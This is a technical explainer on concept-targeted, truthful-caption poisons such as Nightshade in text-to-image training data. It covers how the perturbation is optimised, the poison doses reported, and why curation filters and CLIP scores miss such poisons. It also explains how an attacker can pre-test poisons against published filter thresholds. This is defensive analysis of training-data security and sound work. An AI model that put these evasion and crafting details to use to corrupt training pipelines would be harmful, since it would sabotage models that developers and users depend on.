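# Detecting concept-targeted poisons in text-to-image training data

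## What is a concept-targeted poison with a truthful caption?

A text-to-image generator creates pictures from written descriptions. Its developers train it on hundreds of millions of captioned images, mostly scraped from the web with little moderation beyond automated filters. Anyone who posts pictures online may therefore supply training data, and some people do so deliberately to spoil the generator, a practice security researchers call data poisoning.

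A concept-targeted poison is a training image made to corrupt what the generator draws for one word or style. Enough poisons aimed at "dog" make the generator draw a cat whenever someone asks for a dog. "Dog" is then the target concept and "cat" is the destination concept. Some of these poisons look normal and have truthful captions. The picture shows a dog and the caption mentions a dog, but the image contains a perturbation, a change in pixel values too small for most people to notice. People who assemble training data want an affordable way to find these images before training.

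Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago posted the best-known method, *Nightshade*, in October 2023. They offered it to artists as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to scrape their work, and released it as an app, which people downloaded 250,000 times in five days. The literature calls anyone who makes a poison "the attacker", including an illustrator who only wants to keep their work out of the next training run.

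### How a generator learns from captioned images

Most current generators are latent diffusion models, a design that goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called its features. A latent diffusion model has one encoder for images and one for captions, a denoising network that generates image features, and a decoder that turns those features into pixels.

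One training step runs as follows. The image encoder turns a picture into a compact grid of features, the latent z. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The training program then mixes random noise ε into z, which gives a noisy latent z_t, where t sets the amount of noise. The denoising network receives z_t, t and the features τ(y) of the caption y, and from these it estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network so as to shrink the average of

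‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

over many images and many draws of noise, where ε_θ stands for the network's estimate. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the prompt in place of the caption, and the decoder converts the finished latent into an image.

The generators of 2026 differ in detail from earlier ones, but they still use an image encoder. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) works with Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1. All three learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts the difference ε − z between the noise and the clean latent. Large language models now often serve as the text encoder, as in *Lens* (2026). Lens takes its image encoder from FLUX.2, and an attacker could hope to craft one poison for several generators that share an encoder in this way.

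The denoising network receives the encoder's output rather than the pixels themselves. If the encoder turns a picture of a dog into features like those of a cat, the network trains on the word "dog" paired with cat-like features. An imperceptible change to the picture can affect these features, even though Rombach and colleagues wanted their encoder to drop detail that people cannot perceive. The encoder learned to drop such detail from ordinary pictures, and an attacker who has a copy of it can search for an unusual small change that it preserves.

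### CLIP and the CLIP score

Dataset builders commonly check captions with a different pair of encoders, called CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. A batch of N pairs allows N² ways of putting an image with a caption, of which N are right. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N false ones. For caption features c and image features v, the cosine similarity is

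cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (‖c‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This number is the CLIP score of the pair.

In theory the score can fall to −1, but Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, never observed a negative value and generally found scores between about 0 and 0.4. They proposed multiplying by 2.5 to stretch the scores over the range from 0 to 1, so a raw score of 0.3 becomes 0.75. A threshold from one paper may therefore need converting before it can be used in another. Hessel and colleagues also tested how well the score reacts to a false noun. For each of 32,000 images, they took a true caption and a copy with one noun phrase swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of cases, against 50% for guessing. The score is fairly good at detecting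 captions that are wrong about the main object in a picture.

The generator's image encoder learned from reconstructing images, while CLIP's learned from matching images to text. They represent the same picture differently, so a pixel change that moves the picture far in one feature space may barely move it in the other.

### Wrong captions, true captions and triggers

The simplest way to poison a concept is to pair images with false captions. This is a mismatched-caption poison, called "dirty-label" in papers. To attack "dog", the attacker pairs captions that mention a dog and no cat with pictures that show a cat and no dog. On the web, the caption is usually the alt text, which a browser displays only if the image fails to load, so ordinary visitors don't notice a false one.

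Shan and colleagues tested the attack on 121 concepts, made up of 91 objects and 30 art styles. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept. After they added 500 mismatched pairs for a concept, a CLIP-based classifier failed to recognise that concept in 77% of the images the model generated for it. With 1,000 pairs, the failure rate rose to 92%. Human raters put the two rates higher, at 82% and 98%. Three larger models that had already finished their main training were harder to poison, and it took 750 pairs to reach 85%.

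The mismatch between image and caption that does the damage also lets a person or a CLIP score detect the poison. A clean-caption poison removes that mismatch. The image is a real photograph of a dog and its caption is true, but a perturbation moves the image's features in the generator's encoder towards those of a cat. A human reviewer would pass the pair, and so would many automated caption checks, because the caption is correct.

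The older term "clean-label" has a slightly different meaning. In the 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute, clean-label poisoning means that the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels, which someone else assigns. A person who posts a picture online usually writes the alt text too, and Nightshade's attacker chooses true captions as camouflage. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classes Nightshade as clean-label in the looser sense that its captions are true, and separately lists attacks that falsify captions by corrupting the captioning model.

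Both kinds of poison differ from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd token in a prompt. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) studies a backdoor that is close to concept poisoning, in which the model redirects a source concept to another concept only if the prompt also contains a trigger token. The prompt "a dog" still yields a dog unless the token is added. The attacker in that study also has the model and fine-tunes its weights before passing it on. An attacker who uses concept-targeted poisons can only put images and captions where a scraper will find them, and wants ordinary prompts to fail.

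NIST describes a family of backdoor defences that try to reconstruct the trigger, mostly by assuming it is a fixed pattern. A concept-targeted poison has no trigger, so these defences have nothing to reconstruct. A trainer who asks the finished model for a dog and gets a cat will notice, but by then the training is over, and Shan and colleagues see few remedies beyond going back to an older version of the model.

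### How Nightshade makes a poison

Nightshade grew out of earlier work on shifting an image's features, including Glaze, a tool from the same group. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) explain in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that Glaze moves an artwork's features towards another style, so that a model trained on it fails to imitate the artist, whereas Nightshade targets the link between a word and what the word depicts. Nightshade's extra strength comes from its choice of captions and of the images whose features it shifts towards. Shifting features is not enough by itself. When Shan and colleagues used Glaze to poison a concept, they needed 800 images, about as many as with plain wrong captions.

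Suppose an attacker wants the prompt "dog" to produce cats. The attacker first chooses captions from a large collection of ordinary captioned dog pictures. A text encoder scores each caption by the cosine similarity between its features and those of the word "dog". A caption that is about a dog and little else scores high, while one that mentions a dog in a crowded family scene should score lower. The attacker then draws as many captions as needed at random from the 5,000 highest-scoring ones, so that a defender can't recover the list by running the same ranking.

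The attacker next makes the anchor images by prompting a clean generator with "a photo of cat", once for every poison. These images show a cat as the model already represents it, so they give all the poisons much the same direction. Real photographs would be less consistent because they vary in pose, lighting and background.

The last step joins the two. For a chosen caption the attacker takes the dog photograph x that belongs to it, picks one anchor image a, and searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

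‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here F is the image encoder of a generator the attacker has access to. The first term is the distance between the features of the altered dog and those of the cat. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look to a person, and p is the limit on visible change. The second term is zero while the change stays below p and grows above it, at a rate set by α. Shan and colleagues used p = 0.07 and ran the search for 500 steps, which took 94 seconds per image on a single graphics card of the time. The attacker then posts the altered dog photograph with its original, true caption, but does not post the anchor.

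When a trainer scrapes the picture, the encoder turns it into features that resemble a cat's, while the caption's features represent the word "dog". The denoising network learns to produce the cat-like features when given the caption. After enough such steps, a prompt for a dog leads the network to a cat-like latent, which the decoder turns into a cat-like image. The picture's features don't have to match those of a cat image exactly, and the limit on visible change stops the search before they do.

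A few poisons can outweigh many clean images. Shan and colleagues think this is because clean images of dogs differ in so many ways that their effects on the network partly cancel, whereas the poisons all push it in the same direction. They did not isolate that mechanism in an experiment, but it fits the gap between Nightshade and the Glaze-based attempt.

### Concept sparsity

Poisoning a single concept in a large generator can take far fewer images than earlier attacks suggested, because the poisons compete mainly with clean images of that concept and related ones. For most concepts, these images are a tiny part of the training data, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. Earlier attacks meant to degrade an image classifier's overall performance had to poison about 20% of the training data, and one backdoor attack on diffusion models had to poison half. In a dataset with hundreds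 of millions of images, even 1% would be millions of poisons.

They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, an open dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs that many generators have been trained on. They first counted nouns in the captions and found that over 92% of concepts each appear with less than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. They then included related words, treating two words as related if their features in CLIP's text encoder lie within a set distance. By that count, more than 92% of concepts each have less than 0.2% of the images, or 1.2 million. The table gives some of their examples, with the shares converted into numbers of images.

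| Concept | Share with the word itself | Images | Share with the word or a related one | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 | 1.69% | 10,140,000 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 1,020,000 | 3.28% | 19,680,000 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 0.104% | 624,000 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 192,000 | 0.98% | 5,880,000 |
| anime | 0.027% | 162,000 | 0.036% | 216,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 0.012% | 72,000 |

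"Sculpture" and "anime" are about equally common as words, yet "sculpture" has 27 times as many related images. When the group attacked 15 objects of varying rarity, the count that included related words better predicted how hard a concept was to poison than the count of the word alone. The paper's abstract gives the usual number of images per concept as "on the order of thousands". That fits the small model, which has 2,260 images per concept, but is much too low for LAION-Aesthetic, where even "alien" has tens of thousands.

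### How many poisons it takes

The headline dose is about 100 poisons. Shan and colleagues took three trained models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, and continued training them on the poisons plus new clean pairs from LAION (100,000 according to the main text, 50,000 according to an appendix). Across these three and the model trained from scratch, 50 poisons brought attack success to 70–80%. On Stable Diffusion XL, 100 poisons gave 85% and 200 gave 96%. Success is the share of generated images that a CLIP-based classifier assigns to some concept other than the target, so an image can count without showing a recognisable cat. Clean models score up to 8% on this measure.

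The 100 poisons are best compared with the clean images of the concept in the update, which are far fewer than the 986,000 per concept, on average, in these models' original training. Shan and colleagues put "dog" at 0.1% of the images in LAION, so a random 100,000 would contain about 100 pictures with "dog" in the caption, as many as there are poisons. Still, the result shows that a large amount of earlier clean training gives little protection during an update.

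For training from scratch, the group varied the number of clean images related to a concept and recorded how many poisons it took to reach 90% success. The number needed grew linearly, at about 2% of the concept's clean data. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem*, a doctoral thesis that restates these results, gives a range from 100 poisons for roughly 5,000 clean images to 2,000 poisons for 100,000. "Alien", with 72,000 related images in LAION-Aesthetic, is within that range and would need about 1,440 poisons. "Dog" has 600,000 images even without related words, so it would need at least 12,000. Both estimates rely on measurements from one small model, and the one for "dog" also assumes that the linear trend continues well past 100,000 clean images.

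An attacker does not need to own the model under attack. When 200 poisons crafted on one of the four models were used against another, success ranged from 72% to 90%. Poisoning one word also affects related words, so an attack on "dog" damages "puppy" and "husky" too. In a test on Stable Diffusion XL with 100 poisons, success was 76% for the closest neighbours and 5% for distant concepts, which is no more than a clean model's ordinary error. A Stable Diffusion 2 model trained on 500 poisons still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean images.

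The claim that many small attacks can wreck a whole model needs more caution. Poisoning 250 concepts at once lowered the average CLIP score between prompts and pictures from 0.33 to 0.24, and even unrelated prompts gave poor images. But at 100 poisons per concept, that takes 25,000 poisons, a fifth of all the images in an update with 100,000 clean ones, which is a very different threat from 100 stray pictures.

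These results are all from 2023, on models of that time. Current generators use different image encoders, different denoising networks and much larger text encoders. Poisons could in principle still work through the image encoder's features, but the doses reported in 2023 are a poor basis for predicting how much poison a current model would tolerate.

### Recall, false positives and precision

A detector is any procedure that flags some images as suspect. Its recall is the share of the poisons that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of the clean images that it wrongly flags. Its precision is the share of the flagged images that really are poisons. Recall and the false-positive rate describe the detector's behaviour on each kind of image taken separately, while precision depends also on how common poisons are. If π is the fraction of poisons in the data,

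precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-positive rate)

A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, run on an update of 100,000 clean images and 100 poisons, flags 80 of the poisons and 1,000 of the clean images. Its precision is 80 out of 1,080, or about 7%, so a trainer who deletes everything it flags discards more than twelve clean images for each poison. The 20 poisons it misses may or may not be enough to do harm. On a test set of 100 poisons and 100 clean images, the same detector flags 80 poisons and one clean image, for a precision of almost 99%. Because precision depends on the mix of images, one cannot apply a figure from a test set to a scraped dataset without knowing the mix behind it.

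## What do curation pipelines check before an image is used for training?

Developers discard most of the images they scrape before training, so a poison has to pass their filters even when nobody suspects an attack. These filters remove broken files, duplicates, blurred or ugly images, unsafe content and images with wrong captions, but a clean-caption poison may have none of these faults.

### LAION-5B's rules

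LAION-5B is an open dataset that supplied training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) built it from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive, by extracting the address and alt text of each image that had alt text. After downloading the images, they dropped image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, along with large, redundant and "potentially malicious" images. "Malicious" probably refers to files that could harm the computer that downloads them, since the pipeline has no test for altered pixels.

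The group filtered mainly by CLIP score. It computed the scores with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. For other languages, it used a multilingual version and a cutoff of 0.26. Both cutoffs are strict, since raw scores rarely exceed 0.4. They removed around 90% of the 50 billion candidate pairs and left just under 6 billion. The group also removed illegal content, but it only tagged offensive images, so that users of the dataset could decide whether to keep them.

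The cutoffs, the CLIP model and the code are all public, and LAION-5B lists the score of every accepted pair, so anyone can check whether a poison would pass before posting it. The dataset also contains web addresses rather than the images themselves. A trainer who downloads an image later may get a different one from the one that was scored, for instance because its owner has since replaced it with an altered copy.

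Developers still use this data. The team behind the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) took 1.19 billion records from ReLAION, a revised release of LAION-5B.

### One picture's path through a pipeline

Suppose someone posts a Nightshade picture of a dog with a true caption, and a scraper collects it. The table lists the usual stages the picture would then go through. The order varies between developers. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, puts deduplication last, but many pipelines start with it.

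| Stage | What it tests | Would a clean-caption poison fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Whether the file is intact | No |
| Deduplication | Whether the pool already holds the same picture | Only if it also holds a near-identical copy |
| Size and quality | Whether the picture is large, sharp and well exposed | Possibly, if the perturbation looks like noise |
| Aesthetic score | Whether people would find it attractive | Not if the attacker starts from a good photograph |
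| Safety | Whether it is sexual, violent or illegal | No |
| Caption match | Whether the caption fits the picture | Usually not, because the caption is true |
| Recaptioning | Nothing; a captioner writes a new description | No |
| Final selection | Whether the dataset needs more pictures of this concept | No, and a rare concept gets priority |

Deduplication can detect a poison if the attacker made it by altering a photograph that was already on the web. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that first compares MD5 values, which are fingerprints of a file's exact contents. Any change to the file gives a new value, so this step does not match a poison to its original. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) uses a perceptual hash, a fingerprint of how the picture looks, which stays nearly the same after a small change. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset, adds a network called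 SSCD that detects near-copies. Methods like these would probably find both the poison and its original, but the pipeline would then keep one of them without a rule for preferring the clean one. If an artist has only ever posted the altered version, there is no original to match.

Many developers also remove AI-generated images, which they consider harmful to training. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) uses a classifier to detect them, and Tencent also drops whole sources with a high proportion of such images. These detectors respond to traces that a generator leaves in a picture, so they might also respond to some perturbations. But developers trained them to find generated pictures, and a poison is usually a real photograph with small changes.

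The last stage can help the attacker. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) sorted its pictures into about 285,000 categories. Roughly half had fewer than 100,000 pictures, and it kept all of those pictures while thinning out the common categories. *WeLM-Image* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat, sets a quota for each concept so that rare ones get more exposure. Attacks on rare concepts need the fewest poisons, and the JoyAI-Image rule keeps every such poison that reaches this stage. For a common concept, random thinning should remove poisons and clean pictures at the same rate, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

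The JoyAI team also takes 20 to 50% more pictures from categories that the model handles badly. If a poisoned model drew dogs badly, this rule would add more dog pictures from the same pool, including poisoned ones. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system that searches for more data whenever a failure seems to come from missing knowledge. The Z-Image team's search tool can also find the training pictures behind a failure so that the team can remove them. This is closer to a remedy, but it needs a trained model that has already failed. The search also relies on features shared between images and text, and a poisoned dog picture probably still resembles a dog in those features.

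### Web images and captioners

*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2024. It found no concrete information about the training data or captions for three of them. The developers of nine of the other ten explicitly mention images from the internet. The table shows where the captions came from.

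| Models | Source of captions | Is the captioner public? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | The web | No captioner used |
| DALL-E 3, Imagen 3 | A captioner | No, OpenAI and Google used their own |
| PixArt-α, PixArt-Σ, Kolors, Hunyuan-DiT, Stable Diffusion 3, SANA | A captioner | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion XL, Lumina-T2X, FLUX | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In 2023, OpenAI reported that training on captions from a vision-language model had significantly improved DALL-E 3. Every later model in the survey with documented training data uses a captioner. Recaptioning replaces false captions with true ones, but Wu and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the perturbation from a clean-caption poison, whose caption was already correct.

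Captioners that anyone can download remain common. The JoyAI team used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and the MOSS team used Gemma 4. An attacker can run the same captioner on a poisoned image and check that the caption still describes a dog.

Some pipelines still train on web captions. Alibaba's Qwen team, in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), kept the original captions for one portion of the data because they contain names of plants and cartoon characters that a captioning model may not know. When an image has both an original and a generated caption, the MOSS team uses the original 20% of the time. An attacker's alt text can therefore still be used to train the generator.

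Some developers check the new captions as well. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) uses a vision-language model in a second pass to remove captions that mention things the picture does not show. Tencent compares its captions with the text and named entities that separate tools find in the picture. These checks catch a captioner's mistakes, so they would not flag "a dog", which is an accurate caption in this example.

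### How much recent pipelines discard

Developers disclose much less about their pools than LAION did. The table gives the figures that they do provide.

| Source | Raw images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Schuhmann and colleagues | 50 billion | About 12% |
| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | Over 10 billion | Under 45% |
| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | "Billions" | Not given |
| *JoyAI-Image* | "Billions" | About 34% at the quality filter for 512-pixel training, 20% for 1,024-pixel training |
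| *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | About 5 billion | About 60% |
| *WeLM-Image* | About 5 billion | About 12% |

The data sections of the Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-2.0 and HunyuanImage 3.0 reports do not mention poisoning, and neither do the filtering passages in the Z-Image, JoyAI-Image, WeLM-Image and MOSS-Image reports. Nothing in these documents shows that anyone tested a pipeline against poisons. Companies may have defences that they prefer not to publish because a description would help attackers.

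### Filters that might catch a perturbation by accident

Many pipelines measure an image's entropy (how varied and unpredictable its pixel values are) or compression, but these tests are unlikely to catch altered pixels. Most of the disclosed filters remove images whose entropy or file size is too low, and a perturbation tends to raise both by adding fine variation.

Several pipelines reject pictures whose files are small for their number of pixels. LLaDA-Image requires at least 0.15 bytes per pixel. *HiDream-I1* (2025) and *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) first save each picture as a JPEG, then reject it if the file is unusually small, a sign of heavy compression or missing detail. Z-Image uses the same method to find nearly empty pictures. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) combines file entropy with an estimate of JPEG quality to reject overcompressed pictures. A perturbation would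 usually move a picture further from rejection under all of these checks.

A few filters do work in the right direction:

- The Qwen team's texture filter discards pictures with "overly complex textures", which often come from noise or meaningless patterns.
- Qwen-Image-2.0 has an entropy filter that rejects abnormally high values as well as low ones.
- The Z-Image team scores pictures for "excessive noise", and Tencent counts the noise level towards a clarity score.
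- The JoyAI team uses NIQE, a measure of how far a picture's statistics depart from those of natural scenes, and always rejects very high scores.

Filters of this kind may remove some poisons, especially crude ones, but their developers don't report how many. Developers also have to set the thresholds loosely enough to keep images with fur, foliage, film grain or brushwork, and Nightshade limits how visible its perturbation can be.

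Developers tighten the filters as training moves to larger pictures. The JoyAI team does not apply its quality filter in the first stage, which uses pictures of about 208 pixels, and the Qwen team introduces its texture filter only in the second of seven stages. A generator can therefore learn from pictures that a later filter would reject. However, shrinking a large picture to about 208 pixels may weaken the perturbation.

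Stricter filtering can also make a model worse. The MOSS team trained two small models, one on 1.18 billion ReLAION pictures and the other on only the 43% that met extra conditions, such as an entropy of at least 4, moderate brightness and few watermarks. The model trained on the filtered data did worse on three of four benchmarks and about the same on the fourth. It scored 0.12 for drawing legible text, compared with 0.52 for the other model. Each model was trained only once, and the loss of text may be specific to the conditions chosen, but the team decided against further filtering. It now removes only duplicates and AI-generated images, and mentions flaws such as compression artefacts in the captions. Poisoned images in that pool therefore face no noise limit beyond any that the source datasets had already applied.

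### Why a quality filter is a fixed target

Developers tune quality filters on ordinary pictures, which nobody designed to evade them. The JoyAI team found 90% agreement between its filter and human judgement on a sample, which is good enough for sorting a normal scrape. But developers building a filter to stop an attacker must assume that the attacker will try it out beforehand, and must measure its recall on poisons made with that knowledge.

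Some developers publish the details an attacker would need to test poisons against their filters. LLaDA-Image accepts images with more than 1,024² pixels, a score of at least 60 from ArtiMuse, an aesthetic model, and a score of at least 4.0 from DeQA-Score, a quality model. JoyAI-Image uses the same ArtiMuse threshold in its later training, so one aesthetic check covers both pipelines. HiDream-I1 uses published LAION models to check safety, aesthetics and watermarks. An attacker can score poisons with these models and post only the ones that pass. With more effort, the attacker can also use the scores when optimizing the perturbation, which makes the attack adaptive.

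A filter that an attacker can reliably pass may reduce the number of poisons needed, because it still removes clean pictures. At the 2% dose that Shan and colleagues measured, an attacker needs 2,000 poisons for a concept with 100,000 clean pictures. Suppose a quality filter keeps 34% of the clean pictures, as JoyAI-Image's does at 512 pixels, and every poison passes. The attacker then needs only 680 poisons for the remaining 34,000 clean pictures. If 12% remain, as in WeLM-Image, the number falls to 240. This assumes that the filter removes clean pictures of the concept at its average rate and that the 2% dose still works on current generators.

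Most companies describe a filter's purpose but not its threshold. The Qwen team, for instance, names its texture filter but doesn't publish its threshold. An attacker can allow for an unknown threshold by starting from a large, sharp photograph and making the perturbation smaller. But a smaller perturbation shifts the image's features less, so a secret noise threshold could still force the attacker to post more poisons.

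## Why do image-text alignment scores miss these poisons?

Concept-targeted poisons attack the link between a picture and its caption. Of the filters developers commonly apply, only the caption check compares the two. It catches most mismatched-caption poisons and nearly half of Nightshade's, but the Nightshade poisons it misses are enough for that attack to work.

### How the filter decides

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines a caption filter used in LAION and DataComp, a similar dataset. The filter checks each image-text pair separately and drops any whose CLIP score is below a cutoff.

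Real CLIP features have hundreds of entries, but an invented example with four can show the calculation. The first entry measures how much the input relates to dogs, and the second how much it relates to cats. The third represents something all pictures share, and the fourth something all captions share. The caption "a dog on a beach" has the features (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). Every feature vector in the example has length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of matching entries. For this caption, the score is 0.6 times the image's first entry, because the image's fourth entry is 0.

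| Pair | Image features | CLIP score | At a cutoff of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pair: dog photograph | (0.50, 0, 0.866, 0) | 0.300 | Passes |
| Mismatched-caption poison: cat photograph | (0.30, 0.40, 0.866, 0) | 0.180 | Fails |
| Clean-caption poison: altered dog photograph | (0.48, 0.14, 0.866, 0) | 0.288 | Passes |

The perturbation has made the third picture slightly less dog-like and slightly more cat-like in CLIP's features, which lowers its score by 0.012. The same picture may have moved much further in the generator's features, but the score doesn't use those features. A cutoff of 0.29 would reject the poison, along with every clean pair that scores between 0.28 and 0.29.

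### The test on Nightshade

Shan and colleagues made 300 poisons for each concept they attacked and set the filter so that it wrongly flagged 10% of clean LAION pairs. The filter caught 89% of mismatched-caption poisons and 47% of Nightshade poisons. Removing the Nightshade poisons it flagged lowered attack success by less than 4 percentage points.

The drop is small because 159 of the 300 poisons remain. On Stable Diffusion XL, 300 poisons gave a success rate of 97% and even 100 gave 85%, so removing about half of 300 makes little difference. The filter would have to catch more than two thirds to leave fewer than 100. Even 25 poisons do some harm. With that many, participants in the group's user study rated only 40% of the pictures that still showed the right concept as usable. To leave only 25 of 300, the filter would need a recall of 92%. Mismatched-caption poisons are much weaker, and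 at 89% recall only 33 would remain, far fewer than that attack needs.

Still, 47% is well above the 10% the filter would catch if poisons scored like clean pairs, so the scores contain some signal. If the scores of clean pairs and poisons follow bell curves of equal width, the average Nightshade poison scores 1.2 standard deviations below the average clean pair, and the average mismatched-caption poison scores 2.5 below. Nightshade would then lower the CLIP score about half as much as a false caption does, a larger effect than the group's remark that the perturbations have "limited impact" on alignment models suggests.

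The perturbation may not account for all of the 47%, because the comparison is with LAION pairs in general rather than with the same photographs before alteration. Shan and colleagues also crop each photograph to a square before perturbing it, which can cut off things the caption mentions. Running the filter on the unperturbed crops would show how much the perturbation itself contributes.

A pipeline that uses only LAION's original CLIP cutoff would probably catch fewer than the 47% caught in this test. The test's clean pairs came from LAION, so they had already passed that cutoff, and a second one that removes another 10% of them is probably stricter. Precision would also be far lower in a real scrape than the reported 91% for mismatched-caption poisons and 63% for Nightshade, because those figures imply that poisons made up roughly half of the first test set and a quarter of the second.

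### Why a poison with a matching caption passes

Shan and colleagues argue that alignment scores miss these poisons because the filter measures caption match in CLIP's features, while the poison shifts the generator's features, and that shift carries over poorly to CLIP's.

**The filter measures caption match.** This is true almost by definition, but it has a consequence that Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, work out for attacks on CLIP and on vision-language models. Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour that the attacker wants. They write the change in J due to the poisons as

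ΔJ = R + ε · Σ I(z)

where ε is the poisons' share of the data and R is whatever the approximation leaves out. The sum runs over the patterns z that poisons have in common, such as a link from one concept to another. I(z) is the combined push from the poisons with pattern z. It depends on how many of the poisons have the pattern and on whether they change the model in the same direction. A CLIP score describes a single pair and puts no limit on either quantity, so a set of poisons can score like clean data and still succeed.

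Their experiments support this. A CLIP-score filter that discarded about 5% of clean pairs caught every poison in an attack that used false captions, but none from Shadowcast or MP-Nav, which link one concept to another while keeping each pair plausible. In a separate comparison with the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the filter caught 2% of Shadowcast's poisons and 10% of MP-Nav's, close to the 5% expected by chance. Both attacks target models that write about images, so these figures can't be applied to image generators, but they show that poisons can be harder to detect by CLIP score than Nightshade's.

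**The poison shifts the generator's features.** Nightshade's search minimises the distance to a cat image in those features, so some shift is built in. *CAT* (2025) examined nine related methods, which alter images to protect them from diffusion models. All nine moved an image's latent further than random noise with the same maximum change per pixel. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) fine-tuned the image encoder to resist small perturbations and left the decoder unchanged. This weakened Nightshade, so the attack must work at least partly through the encoder.

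Poisons crafted on Stable Diffusion XL succeeded against DeepFloyd 90% of the time, which is harder to explain because DeepFloyd removes noise from pixels directly and has no latent encoder. The perturbation must therefore change something that a quite different generator also learns from.

**The shift carries over poorly to CLIP, or partly if the bell-curve estimate is roughly right.** Shan and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that the two encoders learned different tasks, so CLIP's responds mostly to high-level features and the generator's perhaps more to fine detail. They did not test this explanation.

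Research on newer image encoders supports their description of the generator's side. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes features learned only from reconstruction as capturing local appearance but not global semantic structure, and *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025) makes much the same point. Neither paper is about poisoning, though, and a difference in what encoders represent doesn't show that CLIP ignores fine perturbations.

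Small pixel changes can shift an image's CLIP features if someone searches for changes that do so. Li and colleagues tried to evade their own detector, which uses CLIP features, with poisons from a backdoor attack. Rewording the text in four ways left the detector's recall at 100%. When they also changed the images, by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, recall fell to 1%, but the attack lost most of its strength too. Nightshade's search doesn't include CLIP's features in its objective, so it isn't designed to move them towards those of a cat. That alone may explain the weak transfer, regardless of the level of detail each encoder responds to.

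The premise could also become outdated. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) trained generators on the features of SigLIP-2, an image-text model of the same general kind as CLIP, and they learned faster than generators trained on the features of FLUX's encoder. To poison such a generator, an attacker would have to move a dog picture towards a cat in SigLIP-2's features, and a caption filter that used SigLIP-2 might then detect the mismatch. The attacker would still have some scope to evade the filter, because the generator uses features for each part of the picture, while a caption score normally uses one summary of the whole. *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* also found that the approach had significant limitations in text-to-image generation and editing compared with mature conventional systems, so it is not yet an obvious replacement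 for them. For conventional generators, Shan and colleagues suggest customising the alignment model so that poisons transfer to it, but leave that to future work.

### Defences built for training CLIP

CLIP also learns from scraped pairs, and false captions on as little as 0.0001% of its data can make it misclassify a chosen image. Several defences try to stop this during training by looking for pairs whose caption is wrong, so they may not suit image generators.

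Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, propose a method called SafeCLIP, which works as follows:

1. It trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone for five passes through the data. Pictures of cats move close to other pictures of cats, and captions about planes move close to other captions about planes.
2. It trains the two encoders together for one pass at a very low learning rate, so that large groups of pictures roughly line up with the right groups of captions.
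3. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair and fits two bell curves to the scores. A pair enters the "safe" set if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9.
4. It trains on the safe pairs in the usual way and uses the images and captions of the other, "risky" pairs only separately. After each pass, it enlarges the safe set by one percentage point.

If an attacker pairs a photograph of a cat with a caption about a plane, the photograph's embedding is near those of cats and the caption's is near those of planes, so the pair gets a low alignment score. Using this score to select a safe set from one million pairs reduced the poisons' share from 0.05% of all the data to 0.000375% of the safe set. The success rate of the targeted attack fell from 93.75% to 0%.

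SafeCLIP would probably process a Nightshade picture of a dog the same way as a clean one. It trains its own image encoder, and the perturbation was designed to fool a different one. If SafeCLIP's encoder still embeds the picture near other dog pictures, the picture matches its truthful caption and the pair can enter the safe set.

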